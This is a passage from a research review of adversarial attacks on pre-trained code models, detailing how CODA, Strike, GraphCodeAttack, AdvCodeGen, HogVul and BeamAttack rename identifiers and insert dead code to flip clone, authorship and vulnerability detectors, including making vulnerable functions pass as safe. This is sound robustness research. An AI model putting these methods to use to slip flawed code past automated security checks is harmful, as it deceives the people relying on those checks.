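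*XOXO* found much larger gaps than that on its own models. Its renaming search, GCGS, misled CodeBERT on 72.27% of the clone pairs, compared with about 43% for RNNS. In vulnerability detection, GCGS also beat RNNS on every model, with up to 50.14% fewer queries. WIR-Random needed even fewer queries against CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, but its success rate was up to 28 points lower. On clone detection, ALERT had found only about a quarter as many of CodeBERT's errors as GCGS, a later search that also only renames.

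## Attack experiments that also change program structure

The attacks described so far only change names, so a classifier that ignored names would withstand them all. It could still depend on other coding habits that do not affect a program's behaviour, such as a preference for `for` loops over `while` loops. Attacks that change program structure test for this. They give the attacker more ways to mislead a model, but they make an already large search even larger, and editing a statement can break a program in ways that consistent renaming cannot.

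### CARROT and its variants

CARROT (2022), from a group that included several of MHM's designers, combines renaming with the insertion of hand-written dead code, such as `if(false)` or `while(false)` blocks whose bodies never run. It searches by hill climbing, repeatedly making the small change that most improves the current version. In its full form, CARROT is a white-box attack because it guides the search with gradients as well as the model's predictions.

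Other variants of CARROT choose the names or the dead code at random. Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, used only the random-renaming variant as a baseline, to keep the setting black-box. Tian and colleagues extended CARROT from C and C++ to Java and Python and ran it with its recommended settings. Results reported for CARROT can therefore come from rather different attacks. Its success rate against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection is 33.72% in Tian and colleagues' experiments and 62.0% in Nguyen and colleagues'.

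### How CODA chooses its changes

CARROT and ALERT start from the program under attack and look for changes that lower the model's confidence. Tian and colleagues argue that there are too many possible names and snippets for this to work well, and that a greedy search easily gets stuck. Their attack, CODA (code difference guided adversarial example generation), starts instead from programs that the model already puts in a different class.

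CODA tries to change a model's prediction for a program x by making x more like a reference program r, which the model labels differently. The reference can't itself serve as an adversarial example because it does something different from x, so CODA copies into x only the differences that don't affect behaviour, such as loop style and variable names.

CODA takes its references from the class to which the target model assigns the second-highest probability for x. In clone or vulnerability detection this is the other class, and in authorship attribution it is another programmer. CODA samples up to 256 training programs from that class that the model classifies correctly, then selects the 64 most similar to x. To measure similarity, it replaces every identifier with the same placeholder, turns each program into a vector with CodeBERT and compares the vectors by cosine similarity. Without the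 placeholder, programs with the same structure could appear dissimilar because their identifiers differ.

An outsider attacking a commercial service would not normally have its training set and would need to find substitute programs. The limit of 64 cannot matter much in authorship attribution, where 66 authors have 528 training files in total, or about eight each. CODA presumably imitates all of one programmer's available files in that task.

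The next step changes the structure of x. CODA has 20 rules in four families:

| Family | Example of a change |
|---|---|
| Loops | a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop, or the reverse |
| Branches | an `if`-`else` chain becomes a series of `if` statements, or the reverse |
| Calculations | `x += y` becomes `x = x + y`, or the reverse |
| Constants | a new variable replaces a constant, or the reverse |

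The branch rules need some care, because the body of the first `if` may change a variable that the next condition tests.

For each rule, CODA counts how often the references contain the form before the change (n_b) and the form after it (n_a). It applies the rule to each matching place in x with probability

P(change) = n_a / (n_b + n_a)

If the references contain 30 `for` loops and 90 `while` loops, each `for` loop in x becomes a `while` loop with probability 90/120, or 0.75. CODA repeats this random process to create 64 versions of x and, without using the target model, keeps the one with the highest average similarity to the references.

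CODA renames identifiers last. It compares each identifier in the references with each identifier in x, using word vectors from FastText, which builds a word's vector from the fragments it contains. It then works through the pairs from most to least similar, making one replacement at a time and skipping any that would introduce a name already in use. It queries the target model after each replacement and stops when the label changes or no pairs remain.

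### The sorting function that CodeBERT took for a palindrome test

Tian and colleagues illustrate the method with a task outside the three covered here, recognising which problem a C program solves. The program under attack sorts an array `a` of length `n` with two nested `for` loops. CodeBERT labels it "sort" with 96.52% confidence, and neither CARROT nor ALERT could change the label.

CODA's reference is a function that checks whether a number is a palindrome. It uses `while` loops, and its parameters are called `t` and `len`. CODA rewrites the sorting function's loops as `while` loops, then renames `a` to `t` and `n` to `len`. The outer loop and the comparison inside it change roughly as follows, with the rest left out:

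```c
/* before */
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) { ... a[j] > a[j + 1] ... }

/* after */
i = 0;
while (i < len) { ... t[j] > t[j + 1] ... }
```

The function still compares neighbouring elements and swaps them when they are in the wrong order. CodeBERT now labels it "palindrome" with 90.88% confidence.

The altered function looks ordinary, and a human reader would have no reason to find the name `len` odd. If anything, the name suits this function better than the reference, where `len` holds the number whose digits the function is checking. The name misleads the model because of the programs it appeared in during training.

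### CODA's results

Tian and colleagues attacked all three models on all three tasks. They call the attack success rate the "rate of revealed faults".

| Task | Target model | CARROT | ALERT | CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 33.72% | 53.62% | 89.58% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 37.40% | 76.95% | 94.72% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeT5 | 84.32% | 82.69% | 98.87% |
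| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 20.78% | 27.79% | 44.65% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 3.50% | 7.96% | 27.37% |
| Clone detection | CodeT5 | 12.89% | 14.29% | 42.07% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 44.44% | 35.78% | 79.05% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 31.68% | 61.47% | 92.00% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeT5 | 20.56% | 66.41% | 97.17% |

CODA has the highest rate in every row. In vulnerability detection, CodeT5's clean accuracy is 63.83%, and an attack that overturns 98.87% of its correct answers leaves a robust accuracy of about 0.7%. In clone detection, CodeT5's accuracy falls from 98.08% to about 57% by the same calculation.

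ALERT's six figures for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT match those in its original evaluation to the second decimal place. Tian and colleagues say they averaged every experiment over ten runs, which would be unlikely to reproduce the old figures exactly, so they probably reused them. The two models' clean accuracies also match the original ones, so reusing the figures is less of a problem than it would be with newly trained models.

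CODA also makes fewer queries and takes less time. Averaged over five tasks (the three covered here, problem recognition and defect prediction), it made 70% to 79% fewer queries than ALERT, depending on the model. The full experiments took 197 hours with CODA, 291 with CARROT and 375 with ALERT. The older attacks still find some errors that CODA misses. On average, only CODA found an adversarial example for 30.68% of the programs, only CARROT for 7.48% and only ALERT for 2.88%.

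### Why the choice of references matters

Tian and colleagues attribute CODA's success to a smaller search space, but their tests suggest that the choice of references matters more than their number. One well-chosen reference worked about as well as 64 picked at random from the training data. CODA's average success rate over the five tasks was 28.08% on CodeBERT, 31.84% on GraphCodeBERT and 27.05% on CodeT5 with the one well-chosen reference, and 30.83%, 29.49% and 26.75% with the 64 random ones. Increasing the number of well-chosen references from 64 to 128 raised the rate on CodeBERT from 73.04% to 76.38%. This larger search space should not have helped if a small one were the main advantage.

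A further test removed the references' influence on the structural changes alone, so that CODA applied its structural rules at random. Its average rate on CodeBERT was then 63.08%, compared with 62.73% without structural changes. On GraphCodeBERT, random structural changes lowered the rate slightly, from 62.41% to 61.98%. Only CodeT5 showed a noticeable difference, with the rate rising from 50.74% to 57.98%. Random changes to loops and branches therefore add little to the effect of renaming on CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT. Structural changes become useful when they make a program more like code from a particular class.

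Without structural changes, CODA's renaming still averages 62.73% on CodeBERT and 62.41% on GraphCodeBERT, compared with 38.48% and 46.69% for ALERT. Names borrowed from the rival class seem more misleading than names that merely fit the surrounding code.

### GraphCodeAttack and its mined patterns

CODA's rules and CARROT's snippets are fixed in advance, whereas Nguyen and colleagues designed GraphCodeAttack to find the code it inserts. It identifies which fragments of syntax are associated with which predictions and inserts them as dead code.

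It begins by running the target model on the task's training programs without using their labels. It then parses each program into an abstract syntax tree, a diagram in which every construct, such as a loop or a comparison, is a node with its parts beneath it. A pattern is a small piece of such a tree, for example an `if` whose condition compares two things. A graph-mining algorithm called gSpan-CORK looks for the set of patterns 𝒫 that best separates programs with prediction 0 from those with prediction 1, by maximising

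q(𝒫) = −Σ_{P ∈ 𝒫} ( |T₀ without P| · |T₁ without P| + |T₀ with P| · |T₁ with P| )

where T₀ and T₁ are the sets of trees with each prediction. Each product counts pairs of programs, one from each side, that the pattern fails to tell apart because both have it or both lack it. Suppose that there are 100 programs on each side. A pattern that occurs in 80 of the first and 10 of the second leaves 20 × 90 + 80 × 10 = 2,600 such pairs. One that occurs in half of each leaves 5,000, so the algorithm prefers the first. With more than two classes, Nguyen and colleagues repeat the mining for each class against all the others.

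Each pattern is a piece of syntax tree, which can show that there is a comparison but not what is compared, so GraphCodeAttack writes the pattern as code with the unknown parts masked. It first removes the program's statements one at a time to find the one that contributes most to the model's confidence, and chooses that place for the insertion. It then uses a decision tree, trained to predict the target model's output from the patterns in a program, to estimate which pattern not already in the program is most likely to change the label.

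GraphCodeAttack keeps the inserted code from affecting the program by changing the condition of an inserted loop or branch to `false && (...)` and putting any other pattern inside a block that never runs. A second pre-trained model, a version of CodeBERT for the program's language, then fills the gaps with code that suits its surroundings. If the result does not parse, the attack tries again up to five times. It keeps inserting patterns until the label changes or it reaches its limit of 2,000 queries or 100 seconds.

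| Task | Target model | CARROT (random renaming) | ALERT | GraphCodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 62.0% | 53.6% | 77.4% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 74.6% | 76.9% | 79.9% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 10.8% | 27.3% | 40.1% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 10.2% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 48.5% | 33.7% | 61.2% |
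| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 59.8% | 61.5% | 84.1% |

GraphCodeAttack, which renames nothing, beats the renaming attacks in five of the six comparisons. The exception is GraphCodeBERT in clone detection, where GraphCodeAttack does worse than both. Its rates are below CODA's in every case, although the two evaluations used different time and query limits.

The successful insertions also differ between models. The most common patterns against CodeBERT in vulnerability detection were all control flow, such as branches and loops, while the three most common against GraphCodeBERT on every task involved variables. Nguyen and colleagues point out that GraphCodeBERT's data-flow graph includes code that never runs, so a dead branch that mentions the program's variables adds false edges to the graph. Attackers can therefore exploit the graph, which was meant to represent how a program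 works.

In vulnerability detection, GraphCodeAttack inserted an average of 56 tokens per function against CodeBERT, and the ratio of inserted tokens to function length averaged 57%. ALERT changed 13% of tokens. In a long function, the inserted code may push some of the original code past CodeBERT's 512-token limit, and the results do not separate the effect of this truncation from that of the inserted patterns. Compilers and simple clean-up tools can easily recognise a constant `false` in a condition, so a defender could remove much of this dead code before running the model.

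### Strike and rewrites from a language model

Strike, which Duan and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a large language model to propose the structural changes, so it needs neither a list of rules nor programs from another class. The default model is OpenChat-3.5, an open model that the attacker can run locally.

Strike parses the program into small blocks and makes three passes over them. The first pass inserts dead code. Its prompt asks for one to four extra lines that look like a developer's temporary checks and that do not change existing variables, call outside methods or affect the control flow. For the function `last` from the earlier example, a suitable suggestion might be:

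```c
int last(int *data, int len)
{
    int pos = len - 1;
    int is_single = (len == 1);
    return data[pos];
}
```

Unlike the body of an `if(false)`, the new line runs, but nothing uses its result. The second pass rewrites control structures in an equivalent form, and the third reorders statements that do not depend on each other. The language model supplies ten versions of each block. Strike discards any that do not parse and keeps the five whose CodeBERT vectors are closest to the original block's.

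To choose which rewrites to combine, Strike tests three altered programs at a time and continues from the one that most lowers the target's confidence in the correct label. For example, if the confidence starts at 0.90 and three candidates give 0.88, 0.81 and 0.93, Strike keeps the second and applies further rewrites to it in places not yet tried. If two batches in a row bring no improvement, it reduces the batch to two programs, and later to one, before ending the pass. The best program from each pass is the starting point for the next.

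If the label still has not changed, Strike renames identifiers. It samples 256 programs from the public, non-test part of the benchmark and takes names from the 32 least similar to the program under attack, whereas CODA borrows from similar programs. For each identifier, Strike considers only the 30 names closest to it by FastText similarity, so the new names are likely to look familiar even though they come from unrelated code. At each step, it tests all the remaining names for every identifier it has not yet renamed and makes the best replacement, even if that fails to lower the confidence. Because it stops only after two such failures in a row, it can sometimes get past a point where a plain greedy search would end.

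Duan and colleagues tested Strike on CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 and counted a success only if the altered program passed their static checks. Averaged over the three models, Strike succeeded on 98.54% of programs in vulnerability detection, compared with 93.32% for CODA and a little over 60% for ALERT. In clone detection it succeeded on 35.50%, compared with 24.55% for CODA. The attacks on vulnerability detection hid flaws about as well as they caused false alarms. Against CodeBERT, Strike made 99.23% of vulnerable functions look safe and 98.50% of safe functions look vulnerable.

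It is not entirely clear which functions those percentages describe. Duan and colleagues say their vulnerability data come from the Juliet C suite, a collection of purpose-written test programs. However, their training, validation and test sets are the same sizes as those for the FFmpeg and QEMU functions in CODA's evaluation, and CodeBERT has the same clean accuracy of 63.76%. Juliet programs would be a different, and probably more uniform, test.

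In clone detection, Strike's 35.50% is a clear improvement over CODA's average of 24.55% under the same conditions, but it is lower than the rates in CODA's own evaluation, which were 44.65% on CodeBERT and 42.07% on CodeT5. CODA's average in this test includes 18.24% on CodeGPT, but its average on CodeBERT and CodeT5 alone is still about 28%.

CODA needed fewer queries than Strike in clone detection but more in vulnerability detection. Against CodeBERT, Strike averaged about 900 queries per program in clone detection and about 1,500 in vulnerability detection. These figures exclude the small number of requests to the language model, 5.4 per program in clone detection and 3.7 in vulnerability detection. On one clone pair, Strike succeeded after only 152 queries by inserting a few lines and changing nothing else, while the four baseline attacks failed after 674 to 2,783 queries.

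### A language model that follows rules

Strike gives its language model so much freedom that nobody can tell afterwards which kind of change the target was sensitive to. *AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model but tells it exactly which change to make. This attack on vulnerability detectors has 19 rules in four groups, covering control statements, nesting depth, identifiers and types, and operators. It parses a vulnerable function, randomly picks a rule that applies to part of it, and prompts GPT-4o-mini to apply that rule while preserving the function's behaviour. If the rewritten function parses, AdvCodeGen submits it to the detector. It makes up to four such changes in succession.

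Some of the rules are less safe than renaming. One turns `if (C1) A1; else A2;` into a `switch` on `C1` that runs `A1` in `case 1` and `A2` by default. Applied literally, this preserves the program's behavior only when the condition equals 0 or 1. In C, a condition such as `flags & 4` can equal 4, and the rewritten code would then take the wrong branch. A language model may adjust the code to avoid this, but the rule does not guarantee it. Jung and colleagues applied four changes in a row to 160 C++ programs that came with unit tests, and 149 still passed.

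Jung and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when it made the detector label a vulnerable function as safe. On the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, AdvCodeGen succeeded 44.16% of the time against CodeT5 and 36.30% against GraphCodeBERT. For CodeBERT, they report 29.15% in one place and 18.88% in another, and their overall average agrees with the lower figure. All of these rates are far below CODA's original results on the same source of data, but in this comparison CODA reached only 29.43% against CodeT5, 19.07% against GraphCodeBERT and 29.75% against CodeBERT. The comparison also includes AACEGEN, introduced in *AACEGEN Attention Guided Adversarial Code Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (2024), which uses a model's attention to decide which parts of the code to alter. It did worse than AdvCodeGen on both CodeT5, where it reached 33.59%, and GraphCodeBERT.

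On BigVul, a larger collection of C and C++ functions linked to published security flaws, AdvCodeGen was much more effective against two of the three models, with success rates of 72.33% on CodeT5 and 67.82% on CodeBERT. Its success rate on GraphCodeBERT was only 14.37%. Jung and colleagues attribute the low rate to the model's graph input. A simpler possible explanation is that their GraphCodeBERT was already a poor detector on BigVul. It recognised 45% of the vulnerable functions, while CodeBERT recognised 88.63%. The functions GraphCodeBERT got right may well have been the easiest ones.

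The most useful experiment applied each rule once, by itself, to every function that contained the relevant construct. Some of the success rates follow. "Misleading prefix" means a change such as `file` to `secure_file`.

| Single change | CodeBERT, BigVul | CodeT5, BigVul | GraphCodeBERT, BigVul | CodeBERT, Devign | CodeT5, Devign | GraphCodeBERT, Devign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if` to `switch` | 64.46% | 79.03% | 18.17% | 9.47% | 16.86% | 5.74% |
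| `for` to `while` | 65.09% | 75.00% | 5.08% | 23.81% | 25.00% | 0.00% |
| Extra brackets | 49.64% | 54.09% | 5.93% | 14.46% | 2.47% | 2.25% |
| Renaming to `var1` etc. | 50.93% | 56.74% | 41.14% | 23.50% | 23.38% | 30.53% |
| Renaming with misleading prefix | 59.43% | 41.08% | 59.43% | 13.66% | 14.75% | 37.61% |

On BigVul, one rewritten loop misled CodeBERT and CodeT5 more often than one renaming did. But adding extra brackets, such as writing `x + y * z` as `(x + (y * z))`, apparently overturned half of the correct answers, even though it should be among the mildest changes possible. Jung and colleagues also asked a language model to transform each function without giving it rules or mentioning an attack. That succeeded on 48.40% of BigVul functions against CodeBERT and 50.00% against CodeT5, almost the same as the brackets. Much of the effect on BigVul may therefore come from having a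 language model write out the function again, perhaps with small differences in layout or comments, and not from the rule it was following. The brackets have less effect on Devign, so the Devign results are probably a better guide to what the rules themselves contribute.

### Alternating between the two kinds of change

CODA and Strike make all their structural changes before they rename anything. HogVul (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), an attack on vulnerability detectors, alternates between the two. It searches for names with particle swarm optimisation, and switches to rewriting loops and branches when the model's confidence has not fallen for a set number of rounds. Each search starts from the best program the other has found. HogVul can therefore find a renaming that works only after a loop has changed, or the reverse.

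On Devign, HogVul succeeded on 89.71% of programs against CodeBERT, 91.60% against GraphCodeBERT and 97.28% against CodeT5. ALERT, which only renames identifiers, reached 78.35%, 79.02% and 81.51%, and DIP, which only inserts dead code, reached 59.75%, 49.45% and 53.05%. Renaming alone therefore beat dead code alone on all three models, but on BigVul DIP beat ALERT against CodeBERT and CodeT5 and matched it against GraphCodeBERT. Yang, He and colleagues also disabled parts of HogVul in turn and found that the full combination did best. Against CodeBERT on Devign, however, HogVul's success rate is only 0.13 percentage points above CODA's 89.58%, so the evidence for alternating between the two kinds of change, rather than applying one after the other, is weak.

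### Do the models rely more on names or on structure?

CODA and Strike can be compared directly through their ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. CODA's figures are averages over its five classification tasks, and Strike's are averages over clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation. In code summarisation, the model writes a description of a function, and the attack succeeds only if that description shares no four-word sequence with the reference description.

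| Attack | Target model | Full attack | No structural changes | No renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODA | CodeBERT | 73.04% | 62.73% | 35.14% |
| CODA | GraphCodeBERT | 73.62% | 62.41% | 26.24% |
| CODA | CodeT5 | 70.96% | 50.74% | 38.21% |
| Strike | CodeBERT | 76.95% | 63.04% | 28.89% |
| Strike | CodeGPT | 65.86% | 53.23% | 29.31% |
| Strike | CodeT5 | 64.74% | 48.38% | 37.52% |

For both attacks and every model, removing renaming lowers the success rate by 27 to 48 percentage points, while removing structural changes lowers it by 10 to 20. The models may therefore depend mainly on names.

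However, CODA's ablation does not compare structural changes and renaming quite fairly. The structural stage produces a single program, chosen without querying the target model, so without renaming the attack gets only one attempt at changing the label. The renaming stage gets a new attempt with every pair of names on its list. Tian and colleagues give another reason for the gap: many programs have no place where a given structural rule applies, while every program has something to rename. Both reasons have more to do with the opportunities each kind of change gives the attacker than with what the model has learned.

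Strike's ablation is better in this respect, because its structural passes query the target repeatedly and can insert lines into almost any program. Renaming still contributes more than these passes. Of the three structural passes, inserting dead code mattered most against CodeBERT, where removing that pass weakened the attack by about ten points. Rewriting control structures mattered slightly more against CodeGPT and CodeT5.

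The table gives no sign of the strong interaction between names and structure that HogVul's design assumes. On CodeBERT, CODA's structural changes alone succeed on 35.14% of programs and its renaming alone on 62.73%. If the two succeeded independently, at least one would work on 1 − 0.6486 × 0.3727, or about 76%, of programs. The full attack succeeds on 73.04%. The same calculation comes within about three and a half points of the real figure in all six rows, though it is rough because the averages combine tasks with very different success rates.

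In the table, attacks that cannot rename anything succeed least often against GraphCodeBERT. This fits Jung and colleagues' tests of single changes on Devign, where rewriting a loop or a branch rarely misled the model but renaming often did. The data-flow graph gives no protection against renaming, but it may give some against changes in control flow, since a `for` loop and the equivalent `while` loop move values between variables in much the same way.

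Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much the models use program structure at all. In *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, they reordered each program's tokens by walking through its syntax tree, which keeps the same tokens but produces text that no longer works as code. In clone detection, GraphCodeBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 95.00 to between 91 and 92, and PLBART's rose slightly under one of the two orderings. A model that can identify clones in scrambled code must rely mostly on which tokens occur rather than their order. Vulnerability detection depended more on order. CodeT5's accuracy fell from 65.78% to 56.88%, losing more than half of its lead over random guessing.

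These edits destroy the program, so they are not adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues also replaced function names with random words, which preserves the program's behaviour if every call changes too, and the classification scores hardly moved. Small average losses like this do not mean that a model is safe from an attacker. Random renaming has little effect on average, as did CODA's random structural changes, but finding the particular change that alters the model's prediction for a given program requires a search.

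Inserted code also makes the two categories hard to separate, because it can add identifiers as well as change structure. GraphCodeAttack renames nothing and still misleads CodeBERT on 77.4% of programs in vulnerability detection, but the dead branches it inserts contain new identifiers and repeat existing ones. The lines Strike adds do the same. When such an attack succeeds, the model may have reacted to the structure of the new statement or to the words in it. Changes such as replacing `for` with `while` come closer to testing structure alone. On Devign, this replacement misled CodeBERT and CodeT5 about as often as one renaming to a meaningless name did, at roughly 24% each, and it never misled GraphCodeBERT.

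## Controlled comparisons of several attacks on the same models

Most reported success rates come from researchers who were introducing their own attack and who chose the baselines and their settings. For example, Yang and colleagues compared ALERT with a version of MHM restricted to names from ALERT's list, and ALERT outperformed MHM in all six comparisons. Du and colleagues ran five existing attacks on the same fine-tuned models and test programs, with MHM using its own random names, and MHM outperformed ALERT in all nine comparisons. ALERT's original lead therefore depended on restricting MHM's names.

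### Five attacks, three models and one protocol

Four of the five attacks only rename identifiers. MHM and WIR-Random use random names, while ACCENT and ALERT use names similar to the originals. Du and colleagues assembled the fifth attack, StyleTransfer, from edits common in earlier work. It swaps `for` and `while` loops, reorders independent statements, turns `switch` into `if`, and adds dead code, `try`-`catch` blocks or log statements. Log statements print something, so strictly speaking they change what the program does. For each program, StyleTransfer generates 500 altered versions and tries them on the target model.

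Du and colleagues attacked CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, the most cited encoder, decoder and encoder-decoder among pre-trained code models. They tested clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarisation, but not authorship attribution. They started with 4,000 programs for each attack and task, minus those that the model already got wrong or that had no identifiers. In total, they attacked more than 150,000 programs and made over 100 million queries.

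The clone detection experiments use Yang and colleagues' sample of BigCloneBench. The vulnerability detection experiments use the OWASP Benchmark, a Java test suite from the Open Web Application Security Project that researchers widely use to evaluate vulnerability detection tools. Version 1.1 is large enough to train on, with 13,041 programs for training and 4,000 each for validation and testing. The choice of dataset greatly affects the results. CodeBERT's clean accuracy is 98.70% on OWASP and 63.76% on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions, while ALERT's success rate against it is 4.23% on OWASP and 53.62% on those functions.

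| Task | Target model | MHM | ACCENT | ALERT | WIR-Random | StyleTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 47.13% | 21.58% | 14.48% | 35.00% | 0.42% |
| Clone detection | CodeGPT | 43.90% | 23.55% | 6.59% | 35.43% | 0.27% |
| Clone detection | PLBART | 45.89% | 51.64% | 9.10% | 30.23% | 0.68% |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 57.12% | 31.10% | 4.23% | 18.17% | 21.97% |
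| Vulnerability detection | CodeGPT | 29.68% | 24.95% | 4.75% | 13.11% | 9.04% |
| Vulnerability detection | PLBART | 25.09% | 35.07% | 17.28% | 22.23% | 25.58% |

Du and colleagues conclude that random names mislead models most often. Across all three tasks, MHM averages 57.83% and WIR-Random 38.77%, ahead of ACCENT at 36.40% and ALERT at 20.32%. Summarisation accounts for much of this lead. In the two classification tasks, ACCENT averages 31.3% and WIR-Random 25.7%, and ACCENT also beats MHM against PLBART in both tasks, so a name close to the original can still mislead the model. MHM and ALERT also search in different ways, so the large gap between them can't come from the names alone.

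The summarisation results also need caution. The five attacks succeeded on an average of 52.25% of programs in summarisation, 24.39% in clone detection and 22.62% in vulnerability detection, and Du and colleagues infer that models are less robust when they generate text. But an attack on summarisation only has to remove the four-word overlap with the reference summary. CodeBERT averaged 18.75 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which measures this kind of overlap, on unaltered programs, so there was little overlap to remove. Summarisation also explains much of why CodeGPT appeared to be the hardest model to attack in this study. CodeGPT had the lowest success rate in 11 of the 15 comparisons, including all five in summarisation but only six of the ten in classification.

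### What each attack costs

Du and colleagues measured each attack's average number of queries and average running time in minutes. The table below averages their figures over the three models and the two classification tasks.

| Attack | Success rate | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | 41.5% | 2,131 | 4.7 |
| ACCENT | 31.3% | 213 | 3.9 |
| WIR-Random | 25.7% | 265 | 0.3 |
| StyleTransfer | 9.7% | 456 | 17.2 |
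| ALERT | 9.4% | 2,586 | 4.3 |

They report that more successful attacks generally need more queries. MHM fits that pattern, but ALERT makes the most queries despite having the lowest success rate, partly because a failed attack uses up its whole query allowance. StyleTransfer, for example, hardly ever succeeds in clone detection and averages 497 to 499 of its 500 permitted queries there. In summarisation, where attacks tend to succeed early, the average is only 366 queries, compared with over 1,000 in each of the other tasks.

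ACCENT achieves about three quarters of MHM's success rate with a tenth of the queries, so it is the better choice for an attacker who pays per query. *Cost-effective adversarial attacks against Code LLM with model attention* (2026) still lists expensive queries and the huge number of possible edits as the two main obstacles to black-box attacks. Du and colleagues did not give the attacks a common query limit, so we can't tell from their results which would do best under the same query limit.

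Running time also depends on work that does not involve the target model. StyleTransfer makes a modest number of queries but is the slowest attack because rewriting the code takes so long. All the attacks needed more queries and more time on programs with more identifiers, and they generally succeeded more often on those programs.

### How much the attacks change

To compare the altered programs with the originals, Du and colleagues used four measures. The identifier change rate is the share of identifiers that the attack renamed, pooled over all k adversarial examples:

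identifier change rate = Σᵢ nᵢ / Σᵢ mᵢ

where program i has mᵢ identifiers and the attack renamed nᵢ of them. The token change rate is the share of all tokens that changed, including keywords and operators in the total. Average edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to get from the old tokens to the new ones. Average code similarity is the cosine similarity between CodeBERT's vectors for the two versions of the program.

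In the earlier function `last`, renaming `data` to `values` and `len` to `size` changes two of the three variables, a rate of 67%. Each variable occurs twice, so four of the function's 25 tokens change, or 16%. Changing `data` to `values` takes five character edits.

ALERT did best on average in identifier change rate, edit distance and code similarity, and ACCENT did best in token change rate. MHM and WIR-Random made the most changes and produced the least similar code. Du and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between success and naturalness, and suggest that random names may work partly because they produce programs unlike anything in the training data.

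The similarity scores are of limited use because they fall in a very narrow range, averaging 0.9716 for attacks on CodeBERT and 0.9701 for attacks on CodeGPT. They also favour ALERT because it already uses cosine similarity between a pre-trained model's vectors to choose its names. The other three measures count changes without regard to meaning, so a short, confusing name can score better than a long, sensible one.

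### Why style changes barely affect clone detectors

StyleTransfer misled the clone detectors on less than 1% of pairs, but the same kinds of edit misled the vulnerability detectors on 9% to 26% of programs. Du and colleagues conjecture that clone detectors learn to ignore such edits because true clones in the training data often differ in the same ways, with statements added, removed or reordered. They did not test this directly, for example by training a detector on pairs without such differences.

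Other attacks only partly support the conjecture. Nguyen and colleagues' GraphCodeAttack misled CodeBERT on 40.1% of clone pairs by inserting dead code, an edit StyleTransfer also makes. A detector that had learned to ignore extra code should not fail that often. GraphCodeAttack is, however, a harder test because it tailors each insertion to the model and often adds new identifiers.

A simpler explanation is that clone detectors make little use of program structure, as Chen and colleagues' experiment with scrambled programs also suggested. A model that mostly compares which words occur in two methods would withstand a change from `for` to `while` without having learned that the loops are equivalent. It would also be easy to mislead by renaming, as these detectors are. Du and colleagues' conjecture predicts the resistance to loop changes but not the vulnerability to renaming.

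The test set may also contribute, because about half of its pairs are non-clones and rewriting a loop is unlikely to make two unrelated methods look alike. This could roughly halve StyleTransfer's success rate, but it can't explain a rate below 1%.

### Which statements matter most

Du and colleagues then attacked CodeBERT with MHM and WIR-Random limited to one or three renamings within a particular type of statement. In clone detection, MHM with three renamings succeeded on 26.05% of programs when it changed identifiers in `for` statements, 23.89% for `try`, 23.37% for `if` and 11.26% for `return`. In vulnerability detection, its highest rates were 21.07% (`if`), 19.81% (method names and parameters) and 18.40% (`for`). WIR-Random's rates were lower throughout.

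Part of the difference comes from how many identifiers each type of statement contains. In vulnerability detection, MHM's rates for `return` (10.60%) and `throw` (7.37%) are the same with one renaming as with three, presumably because those statements seldom contain a second identifier. With a single renaming, the gaps between statement types are much smaller, and MHM's rates range from 10.81% to 16.11% in clone detection and from 7.37% to 12.38% in vulnerability detection. Identifiers in `for` and `if` statements seem to matter more than others, but less than the results for three renamings suggest.

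### BeamAttack against ALERT

These results determine the order in which BeamAttack works through a program. Du and colleagues compared it with ALERT on the three original datasets and three new ones. The new clone detection dataset has 4,000 test pairs of programs from Google Code Jam, the contest that also supplies the authorship data. The new vulnerability detection dataset is the Java part of the Juliet Test Suite, with 2,954 test programs. The new summarisation dataset is TL-CodeSum.

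| Dataset | Task | CodeBERT, ALERT | CodeBERT, BeamAttack | PLBART, ALERT | PLBART, BeamAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench | Clone detection | 14.48% | 22.43% | 9.10% | 13.14% |
| Google Code Jam | Clone detection | 6.85% | 11.84% | 36.67% | 47.32% |
| OWASP | Vulnerability detection | 4.23% | 5.04% | 17.28% | 19.17% |
| Juliet (Java) | Vulnerability detection | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.78% | 1.09% |
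| CodeSearchNet | Summarisation | 48.58% | 51.46% | 54.37% | 58.29% |
| TL-CodeSum | Summarisation | 31.87% | 44.23% | 55.27% | 67.29% |

BeamAttack had a higher success rate than ALERT in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by about 21% in relative terms, and used fewer queries in 15 of them. It averaged 1,690 queries, compared with 1,920 for ALERT. BeamAttack also renamed a smaller share of identifiers, although its average edit distance was slightly larger.

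The results on the new datasets are more convincing because Du and colleagues worked out the order of statements from attacks on the original test sets and then evaluated BeamAttack on those same sets, which could have given it an unfair advantage. BeamAttack also leads on Google Code Jam, which shows that its lead carries over to other programs. The Juliet results add almost nothing, because on CodeBERT the difference between 0.14% and 0.17% is about one program.

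One OWASP program has a path traversal flaw because it uses a cookie value in a file path without checking it. BeamAttack started with the identifiers in the `if` statements, and its successful renaming included `cookies` to `Cooks` and `param` to `ram`. ALERT did not rename `cookies`. Names from a pre-trained model are not always sensible, since few developers would call a list of cookies `Cooks`.

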